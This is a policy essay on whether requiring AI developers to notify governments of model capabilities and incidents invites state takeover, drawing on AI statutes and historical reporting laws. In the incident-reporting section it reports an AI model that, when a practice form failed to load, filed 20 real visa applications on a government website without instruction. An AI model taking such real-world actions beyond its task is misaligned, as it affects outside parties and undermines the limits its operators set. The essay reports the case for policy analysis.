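# Does telling governments early about powerful AI invite a state takeover?

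## What developers must tell governments, and what a state takeover could mean

"Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company normally learns what a new model can do before outsiders do. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have responded with notification duties, which require developers to tell a government about a model, a capability, a test result or an incident. The US federal government asks for similar information by agreement. The purpose is to restrain developers by making it harder for them to withhold dangerous discoveries.

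One objection to these duties is that a government that learns early about a powerful technology may want to have it rather than regulate it. It could seize the company, order the company to help, or launch a government AGI project, which is a state-run or state-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work). State appropriation is the general term for a state taking ownership, control or use of a company's technology, with or without compensation.

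Suppose a developer finds, in its own tests, that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, and must report this to a government that would like to be able to do the same. Something close to this has happened. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos beats humans at some tasks in cybersecurity and in devising offensive cyber operations, and the company gave it only to a select group of technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes that decision and relays reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The article presumes that the NSA wanted them for later attacks, and the agency does have an offensive mission as well as a defensive one.

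So a report about the hacking model would reach officials with opposing interests. Those who protect hospitals and banks want warning so that they can patch software before attackers get a similar tool, while those who run intelligence operations want the tool itself and might prefer that nobody patched anything. One person can hold both interests. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has the director of the NSA use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

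### Four kinds of notice

"Telling the government" can mean at least four things, and they put very different amounts of power in the recipient's hands.

An existence notice tells a government that a model exists or soon will. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires one. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's compute-based test for "systemic risk", or once the provider knows that it will. Article 51 presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission learns which companies to contact and roughly how many are developing models this large. It learns little about how dangerous a model is, because the amount of compute used in training doesn't show whether the model can, for example, hack computer systems.

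A capability notice describes what the model can do, usually as a test result or a risk assessment. Officials can use it to warn likely victims, plan defences or ask the developer to wait. They can also work out whether the capability is worth having and which company has it. But learning about a capability, such as a model's success in breaking into a bank's test network, doesn't give officials the ability to use it.

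An incident notice describes what went wrong. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the example of an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this to the government itself. Officials can use such reports to trace a fault, warn whoever the model affected and, with enough reports, see which safeguards keep failing. Hoefer also notes that a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which is what a regulator or prosecutor would most like to establish. An incident notice therefore gives the recipient some leverage over the company, though not over the model.

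The last kind is pre-release access, which lets government testers use the model itself before the developer offers it to others. Its main merit as a safety measure is that testers no longer have to take the company's word for anything. But testing a model's hacking ability is hard to separate from using it. Someone who checks whether the model can find an unknown flaw in real software may discover a real flaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the federal review window as time for agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications. The form of access also matters a great deal. The company can cut off testers who send queries to its servers, but a government with a copy of the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) could run the model without the company. Executive Order 14409 uses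 only the word "access" and leaves the limits on use and disclosure to a framework that agencies were to design with developers.

### Who has to report, and how fast

In the United States the binding duties come from the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their vocabulary. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both put extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

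- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Federal arrangements are looser. In addition to the executive order, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has demanded since October 2026 that developers disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who oversees research and engineering, to work out a reporting process at its first formal meeting. The next day, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The visa case fits their definition, which covers an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise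 its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

| Rule | What it asks for | From whom | How fast | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk test; serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Two weeks; incidents without undue delay | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Incidents: all frontier developers. Summaries: large ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; summaries every three months by default | Yes, since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
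| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact | Incidents: all frontier developers. The rest: large ones | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; summaries every three months by default; statement at least every two years | Yes, from 1 January 2027; for large developers up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
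| Executive Order 14409 | A check on whether a model is "covered"; access to it if so | Developers that choose to take part | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No |
| White House incident demand, per Hoefer | Incidents involving a developer's models | AI developers | Immediately | No statute; process still in design in October 2026 |

Under the laws in this table, the duty to report the hacking model is weaker than the word "must" in the example suggests. Both state laws count something as a critical safety incident only if stolen weights or a loss of control have caused death or injury, a catastrophic risk has materialised and done harm, or the model has deceived its developer to get round controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A capability found in testing is none of these. It might appear in the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, if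 the company is large enough. Even then, the wording on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so a model that just makes a human hacker much better could fall outside it. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but not until they deploy the model.

The federal government would hear directly only if the developer volunteered. The Congressional Research Service says major developers may decline to take part, which it lists as a possible gap in the order. The federal government could also hear indirectly from California, whose Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. California's statute doesn't list the quarterly summaries among the documents they may pass on. New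 York's office may send both incident reports and quarterly summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion. This difference matters a good deal for the hacking model, because the capability is most likely to appear in a quarterly summary.

Both laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer has to assess what criminals might do with its model, or what the model might do by itself, but not what a federal agency might lawfully do with it. The two statutes are fairly complete as restraints on companies, but they contain almost nothing that restrains the federal government once it has the information.

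Some members of Congress want to turn the duty in the example into law. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a rewrite of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Tam notes in *United States* that the mandatory federal proposals had not become law as of late November 2026.

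### The ladder of state control

"Takeover" covers a range of arrangements. From lightest to heaviest:

1. Information. Officials know what the company has reported, and the company decides everything else.
2. Testing access. Government staff use the model before other customers do, within agreed limits.
3. Release control. A government decides when the company may offer a model, and to whom.
4. Compelled assistance. A legal order makes a private company supply a product, access or technical help. One possible instrument is the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950 that lets the president demand industrial information and give defence orders priority.
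5. Shareholding. The state acquires part of the company, with or without votes.
6. Ownership. The company or its assets pass to the state. This is nationalization in the strict sense.
7. A single government project. The state gathers the leading companies' researchers, chips and models into one AGI programme.

The more control a state takes over AI development, the greater the worry about concentration of power, where so few people control decisive AI capabilities that others cannot check them.

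The Cairo Review uses a coarser scale with four stages: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and hard nationalization. The "operational integration" stage doesn't match any single rung of the scale above. It consists of classified development work, dependence on defence contracts and government priority over computing hardware and power, all of which can build up without anyone issuing an order. The article predicts that the United States will move up the scale in stages and treat outright seizure as an option for a crisis.

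The rungs are only roughly in order, and shareholding is the most out of place. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that any public stake should sit in a ring-fenced fund, with capped or suspended votes and no special power over what a model outputs. On those terms, a government with 5 percent of a company would share in the profits but decide nothing, whereas a veto over releases would give it a great deal of control even if it owned no shares.

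Control can change hands in this way because owning a model means holding several rights that can be separated: to run it, to choose who else may run it, to refuse a customer, to change it and to collect the income. Suppose a government sets the release date of the hacking model, picks the twenty firms that may have it, and keeps a copy for its own operations over the developer's objection. The shareholders still own the whole company and collect the firms' fees, but they have lost control of nearly every decision that made the model a concern. This drift is called soft nationalization. State control grows through contracts, shares, access rights and release conditions while the company stays mostly in private hands.

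A government may well prefer not to take over an AI company directly. The Cairo Review points out that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. According to the article, China is likely to hold back from seizure too, even though it has much stronger means of coercion. Officials there can already steer companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and a seized laboratory might lose the researchers who made it valuable.

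### Two expectations

Those who expect restraint see notice as a check on private companies that would otherwise answer to no one. They expect the developer of the hacking model to report it early, officials to press for safeguards or a delay, and operators of critical networks to get time to patch, with the prospect of penalties discouraging concealment. The legislators behind SB 53 argue that timely reporting lets public authorities monitor and respond. On this view, the law can also limit what the government does after it receives notice. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which companies would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Only Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Notice might also make a takeover less likely. The Cairo Review says Washington could be pushed towards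 heavier control if officials learn too late about a major training run or jump in capability.

Those who expect appropriation argue from the government's motives. A government in rivalry with another great power learns from the developer's report that a useful weapon exists, how good it is and which company has it. It already has a motive to act on this, and earlier, lesser forms of state involvement give it staff who know the model and officials used to asking for more. The developer has also weakened its own case for being left alone, since a company that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has, in The Cairo Review's words, "conceded the central premise behind state control". The agencies involved would not be acting against instructions either. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order on voluntary testing, directed the national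 security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their own personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service.

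## 1946 to 2025: What states did with reports under earlier laws outside AI

Governments collected reports about dangerous or valuable technology long before frontier AI, and what they did with those reports is some evidence on which of the two expectations is right. In several cases the state later owned, suppressed or used what people had reported. In others, officials read the reports and let almost everyone carry on. A handful of laws can't show how often reporting leads to appropriation, but they are more useful for working out which features of a reporting law make it likely.

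### Atomic inventions

The most complete appropriation came in the United States, under section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to a text of the Act on the NSA's website, the section applied to anyone who made an invention useful in producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) or in using atomic energy for a military weapon. The inventor had to file a complete description with the Atomic Energy Commission, which the Act created, within sixty days of the latest of three dates: the Act's passage, the invention's completion, and the day the inventor first had reason to think it useful for one of these purposes. Inventors who described the invention in a patent application within that time didn't have to file a separate report.

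The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it cancelled existing ones. Wright (1963), in the federal appeals court opinion *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, explains the cancellation as a way to make the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. Owners of cancelled patents had a right to compensation, and the Atomic Energy Commission could pay awards to people who reported new inventions. The Commission was a civilian body, but it had to consult a Military Liaison Committee with members from the Departments of War and the Navy (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946).

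So one statute imposed the duty to report, created the agency that received the reports and granted the power to take property. This is still weak evidence that reporting invites a takeover, because the takeover didn't depend on any report. Congress had already decided that the state would own the field, after a war in which the state had built the industry. The reporting duty helped the Commission find inventions that might otherwise have stayed outside its monopoly.

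The duty's later history supports this reading. Amendment notes on govinfo show that in 1961 Congress extended the deadline from 90 days to 180 and removed the separate clauses on atomic weapons. A later text, which WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) reproduces, still requires a full report on any invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy. Private companies now own reactors and fuel, and hold patents on them. The duty has therefore lasted for decades without the monopoly it originally served.

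### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 relies on patent applications, which inventors would file anyway, and doesn't oblige them to report anything. An application has to be detailed enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified. A 1971 edition included chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats.

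If a private invention looks sensitive, the Patent Office opens the application to the defence agencies. The statute, in the text that WIPO reproduces, requires each person who reads the application there to sign a dated acknowledgement, which at least leaves a record of who has seen it. If the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025). An agency that may want the invention for itself can therefore decide whether anyone else learns of it.

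While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and must not disclose the invention. Someone who breaks the order risks a fine, up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent. The inventor can petition for the order's removal and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks success is unlikely because the inventor may not know why officials picked out the application. The Act provides for compensation for losses caused by secrecy and for any government use of the invention, but Nestor quotes a House committee's 1980 finding that this right "appears more illusory than real". One difficulty is that inventors must prove what they lost on an invention they are not allowed to show to a buyer.

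This is a partial form of appropriation. The inventor keeps the legal claim to the invention and loses control of it, possibly for good.

The number of orders in force rose from 5,915 at the end of fiscal 2020 to 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to Patent Office figures tabulated in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In fiscal 2024 the office imposed 356 new orders, nearly three times the 125 of the year before, and rescinded 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543. The video isn't an official source, but its total is consistent with *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online explainer that now includes figures from after its publication date. The explainer gives 102 new orders and 30 removals for fiscal 2025, which brings the 2024 total to 6,543.

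Much of this secrecy has little to do with the state taking a stranger's work, because most orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Of the 674 new orders in fiscal 2020 to 2024, Aftergood's table lists 76 as involving private inventors, with none among the 356 from fiscal 2024. The share was much higher in fiscal 2018, when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 private inventors among 85 new orders. It called such orders constitutionally suspect because they stop a private citizen or business from speaking. The orders also vary in severity. In fiscal 2024, 145 were of the export-control type, which lets the inventor seek patents in certain foreign countries, while 94 covered classified material.

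Orders are also rare compared with filings. In 2015 the Patent Office issued 95, or about one for every 6,600 applications. Hardly any applications have military value, so the low rate is weak evidence that the government shows restraint with the few inventions an agency wants.

In 1978, two of these secrecy orders were imposed on cryptographers. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler by a group of inventors that included Carl Nicolai. The NSA prompted both orders. It breaks other countries' codes, so it had good reason to dislike strong private encryption. Davida's university protested, the press took up the story, and officials withdrew both orders before the end of the year. The dispute was part of a wider argument over government control of private research. The U.S. House of Representatives'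 *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) gave public cryptography its own chapter, alongside patent secrecy and atomic data.

An agency with a motive to suppress an invention and the legal power to do it can still fail. In this case, it failed because of publicity and a university that was willing to protest. An engineer working alone, under orders not to describe the invention to anyone, would have had a much harder time resisting.

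### Software flaws in China

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies published rules on security flaws in network products, and the rules took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Article 7.2 requires companies to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovery (The Strategist, *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*). Companies may not disclose the flaws to foreign entities, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*.

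The usual defensive reason for a rule like this is that a ministry told about a flaw can press the manufacturer to fix it. But an unpatched flaw is also a way into every computer that runs the product. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, intelligence agencies and military hackers generally spend millions of dollars on the grey market, and thousands of hours of work, to obtain such flaws. Under the Chinese rule, companies hand them over free of charge before releasing a patch.

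The Strategist infers that spies receive the reported flaws, partly from how the Chinese government is organised. A government infographic encourages companies to also share flaws with a second database, under a centre overseen by the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The article calls it reasonable to assume that the MSS benefits. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) makes the stronger claim that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government, and adds that it often employs contractors for its operations. According to The Record, the study by Cary and Del Rosso makes clear that information about the flaws reaches state-sponsored hackers.

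In leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, employees chat about a request to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, for unpatched flaws that researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, as calling the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The flaws came from the contest, not from reports under the 2021 rule. The files make it more plausible that Chinese agencies pass such material on, but they don't show how the rule itself works.

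These accounts come from outside observers, some of them in rival governments, so they may be biased. But they agree with one another, and the conduct they describe would be easy. A good description of a flaw gives an attacker most of what it needs, so if the MSS can read the database, it wouldn't have to seize a company or order anyone to help.

Like China, the United States government keeps some security flaws for its own use, but China also makes it compulsory to report flaws to the government. Recorded Future contrasts China's system with the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh a flaw's intelligence value against public safety and generally favour disclosure.

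### Product changes in Britain, and the order to Apple

Section 21 of the UK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State serve a notice requiring a telecoms operator to tell the government about planned changes to its services. The notice specifies which kinds of change the operator must report. According to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* by techUK, a technology trade body, the power covers operators that already assist with warrants and whose data has significant operational value. For example, a notice could require a messaging company to report a plan to encrypt messages so that it can no longer read them itself.

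techUK also relays the Home Office's assurance that the notification requirement gives the Secretary of State no power to prevent a change. That is fair as a description of section 21 alone. But the government also has an older power, the technical capability notice, with which it can order a company to keep the ability to provide access to data. A company may ask for a review of such an order. Under section 18 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, it then doesn't have to comply with the disputed part until the review ends, but it mustn't make relevant changes to its services in the meantime either. Suppose the messaging company gives notice of its encryption plan. Officials can respond with a technical capability notice, and if the company contests it, the plan has to wait. Neither power is a veto, but together they can work like a temporary one.

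In February 2025 the press reported that the UK government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data in its iCloud storage service. Apple then withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from the United Kingdom. The order suggests that a ministry which receives notice of stronger encryption would want to stop it, and would be willing to use compulsion to try. It doesn't support the conclusion that advance notice led to compulsion, because Apple had announced the encryption publicly in 2022 and the government needed no confidential warning to know about it.

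### Company acquisitions in Britain

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to report certain deals and gives the government strong powers to intervene, which it seldom uses. Anyone buying a large enough stake in a company in a sensitive sector, such as defence or AI, must notify the government before completing the purchase. Officials can "call in" the deal for a full assessment. After the assessment, the government can make a final order, which the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) defines as a binding document that imposes conditions on an acquisition, prohibits it or unwinds it.

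The UK government received 1,324 notifications under the National Security and Investment Act in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Bristows reports that officials reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions and called in 54 of them (4.4 percent), along with six that nobody had notified. The government made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before (Dechert, *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report*, 2026). It blocked one acquisition and let 98.9 percent proceed without intervention (Goodwin, *UK National Security and Investment Regime*, 2026).

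Like the patent figures, the low rate is weak evidence of restraint, because the duty to file covers whole sectors and many of the filings are bound to be harmless. Judged by rate alone, US patent secrecy would look even more restrained, with one order per 6,600 applications.

The better evidence for restraint is that a final order can stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British chip designer but leaves the chip designs with the company. Officials don't acquire a technology by reading the filing, and an intelligence agency can do little with the news that one firm wants shares in another, beyond advising on whether to allow it. The government must also publish a notice of every final order, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order may not even describe the invention. Goodwin reports that proposed reforms would narrow the mandatory filing rules for some sectors, including AI, and widen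 them for others, such as data centres. A government would be unlikely to ask for fewer AI filings if it used them to find technology to take.

### Whether limits on use survive an emergency

A legislature that expects some people to want to misuse a report could forbid them to use it. The best-known example is the US census. By 1940, federal law restricted people's individual answers to statistical purposes. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give census records to any agency that requested them in writing for use in the war. In 1943, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The confidentiality rule returned after the war.

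Officials could do this legally because Congress had changed the law. The change also applied to answers people had already given in 1940 on the understanding that no one would use them this way. A company that reports a capability under a promise of limited use would be in the same position, because it couldn't take back its report if the law changed. It could withhold later reports, at some legal risk.

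A national emergency suspended a limit on patent secrecy without any new legislation. Secrecy orders began as temporary measures in the First World War and returned in the Second. After 1945 the Patent Office rescinded 6,575 of them, but nearly 2,400 were in force again by 1951. Nestor explains that Congress passed the 1951 Act in anticipation of a peace treaty with Japan, which would end the wartime basis for secrecy. Under the Act, a peacetime order lapses unless the agency renews it each year, but orders continue automatically during a national emergency. President Truman had declared one in 1950 and it lasted nearly three decades, so the yearly renewal rule didn't really operate until 1979.

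The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has had trouble even without an emergency. It encourages companies to share information about software flaws and attacks with the government and with each other. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies get protection from several kinds of liability and keep their trade secrets, while federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes. An industry representative in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) says the information lets agencies, including the FBI, warn potential victims before an attack reaches them. Those who expect states to show restraint have this kind of use in mind. The material is much like what Chinese companies have to report.

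But Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, and it did so on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. A funding bill revived it from 12 November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again early in 2026 before Congress extended it through September and then, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, through 11 December. Federal News Network identifies the main obstacle to a longer renewal as Senator Rand Paul, who wants the same bill to address free speech concerns. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks and utilities are among those pressing for it. At the start of December 2026 the law was in force but due to expire within days. Congress was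 still arguing over the spending totals it had to settle by 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

Sharing under this law is voluntary, which gives companies some leverage because they can stop if the limits on use lapse. In a July 2026 letter that Federal News Network quotes, industry associations said that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, was "fundamentally at risk" without the law's protections. If reporting were compulsory, the government would still receive reports after the limits lapsed, so it would have less reason to keep the limits in force.

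On this record, statutory limits on use don't reliably survive an emergency, and they can fail in calmer times for reasons unrelated to the reports. They may still do a lot of good between emergencies. But they bind the agency that holds the information, and a frightened legislature can remove them. Information that was never in the report is safer. The Census Bureau couldn't have supplied those names in 1943 if it had only ever collected totals.

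### What separates the cases

| Law | What people report, and when | Who receives it | Power attached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Full description of weapon-related inventions; 60 days | Atomic Energy Commission | State monopoly; no private patents on weapon inventions | State ownership of the field, which Congress had decided on in the same Act |
| US Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Patent applications; no separate duty or deadline | Patent Office, then defence agencies | Secrecy orders | 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, and probably 6,543 a year later |
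| The same Act, cryptography orders of 1978 | Patent applications | Patent Office, then the NSA | Secrecy orders | Officials lifted both orders after protests |
| China's rules on software flaws, 2021 | Flaws; two days | Industry ministry | Ban on disclosure to foreign entities | Intelligence service very probably uses the flaws |
| UK Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, 2024 | Planned service changes that a notice specifies; in advance | Secretary of State | No veto, but separate orders and a freeze during review | The 2025 order to Apple used a separate power, on a feature already public |
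| UK National Security and Investment Act, 2021 | Purchases in sensitive sectors; before completion | Government's Investment Security Unit | Conditions, prohibition or unwinding | 1,324 notifications and nine final orders in 2025-26 |
| US census law | Individual answers at each census | Census Bureau | None; statistical use only | Congress lifted the limit in 1942, and it returned after the war |
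| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Flaws and threats; voluntary | Federal agencies | None; use limited to cybersecurity | In force until 11 December 2026, after two lapses |

Neither deadlines nor the share of reports that lead to an order explains the difference between these outcomes. Having a civilian recipient doesn't help much either. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US Patent Office and China's industry ministry are all civilian bodies, but the material each receives can reach people with military or intelligence uses for it. Anthropic's draft bill and Representative Moran's would both send reports to the Department of Commerce. On this evidence, that choice will matter less than the rules on who else may read them.

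In the cases that went badly for the people reporting, someone who could read the reports had a use for their contents and could act on them. Sometimes the law gave that reader power over the person reporting, as with atomic inventions and secrecy orders. In China, the report itself was enough to act on. Officials who screen British acquisitions have plenty of power, but the filings contain nothing they would want to take. War agencies had a use for census answers, but the answers were safe as long as those agencies had no access to them.

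These features make appropriation likely but not certain, as the NSA found in 1978. They also suggest that the kinds of notice in AI laws carry quite different risks. An existence notice under the EU AI Act resembles a British acquisition filing, while handing over a model's weights would be closer to the Chinese case, because the state would have little left to seize. After a capability notice, officials would still need a way to obtain the model, so the risk depends on the government's other powers over the developer. The first US reporting rule for AI, in 2023, rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government such powers.

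## 2023 to January 2025: The first US reporting rule and the argument that early notice invites a takeover

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the largest AI models. Officials publicly presented the rule as a safety measure, but its legal authority came from a statute about supplying the country's defence. This makes the rule a useful case for anyone who suspects that reporting leads to a takeover.

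### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that do very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It required Commerce to set the technical conditions for coverage after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce did so, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that California and New York later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

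Developers of these models had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and what the company did in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to get, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The hacking model from the earlier example would have fallen under software flaws if its training was large enough, but the state laws now in force might not cover it.

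Anyone who had or was acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so officials could have used these reports to see where the next covered models could be trained.

This amounts to an existence notice plus a capability notice. Section 4.2 didn't give the government access to any model or a copy of its weights, although officials would have learned who held the weights and how securely.

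### The Defense Production Act's information power

Section 4.2 relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony where this helps to administer the Act. Section 705 covers only information gathering, but the president also has a separate power under the Act to compel supply.

Bullock explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, including a 1994 survey of the AI industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls, collected the first reports under the order in the same way. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models.

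Officials described the purpose as safety. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that month that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it". She didn't say what the government might do next, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, was a little more specific, saying that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release to the public (Carrier Management, 2024). The White House announced in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that companies "now must share this information", although Commerce had so far issued only the survey.

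In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require a company to email it every quarter if the company planned, within the next six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the threshold. A notice on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The questions would have to cover the subjects in the order but could go beyond them ("may not be limited to"). Bullock adds that companies that didn't comply could face civil and criminal penalties.

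This meant officials could hear about a model before its developer had begun to train it. Few companies would have had anything to report at first. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the order's minimum.

BIS's reasons for the proposal were quite different from Buchanan's. It wrote that the government "must be ready to take actions" to make sure that US companies' models are available to the defence industrial base, the firms that supply the military. It said more capable models could improve products such as missile launchers, devices for intercepting signals and cybersecurity software. The reports would help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of particular models, and which models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities,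 so that the government could counteract them and check that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

This is the best documentary evidence from the period for those who expect appropriation. The agency that would receive the reports said in advance that it wanted them partly to secure use of the technology. But the wording is weaker evidence than it looks. The Act authorises action for the national defence, so BIS lawyers had to tie the rule to defence supply even if everyone involved cared only about safety. "Available" could also mean only that a defence contractor can buy a licence. Still, later officials could rely on the defence rationale even if lawyers included it only to satisfy the statute.

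Choosing a civilian agency wouldn't have kept military users away either. BIS says it conducts its industry surveys at the request of other bodies, including offices in the Department of Defense and the armed services.

### Objections to the rule

Most of the trade groups' complaints were about workload. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected to quarterly reporting, and the Chamber wanted annual reports instead. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, asked for changes to keep the rule from holding back open-source AI.

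Some companies and trade groups worried about who might see the reports. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, wanted a more secure channel than email, a commitment to collect no more data than necessary, and an explicit exemption from public records requests. Section 705 already prohibits disclosure, but the prohibition does not apply if the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. That exception would apply in the kind of crisis when a company would most want confidentiality.

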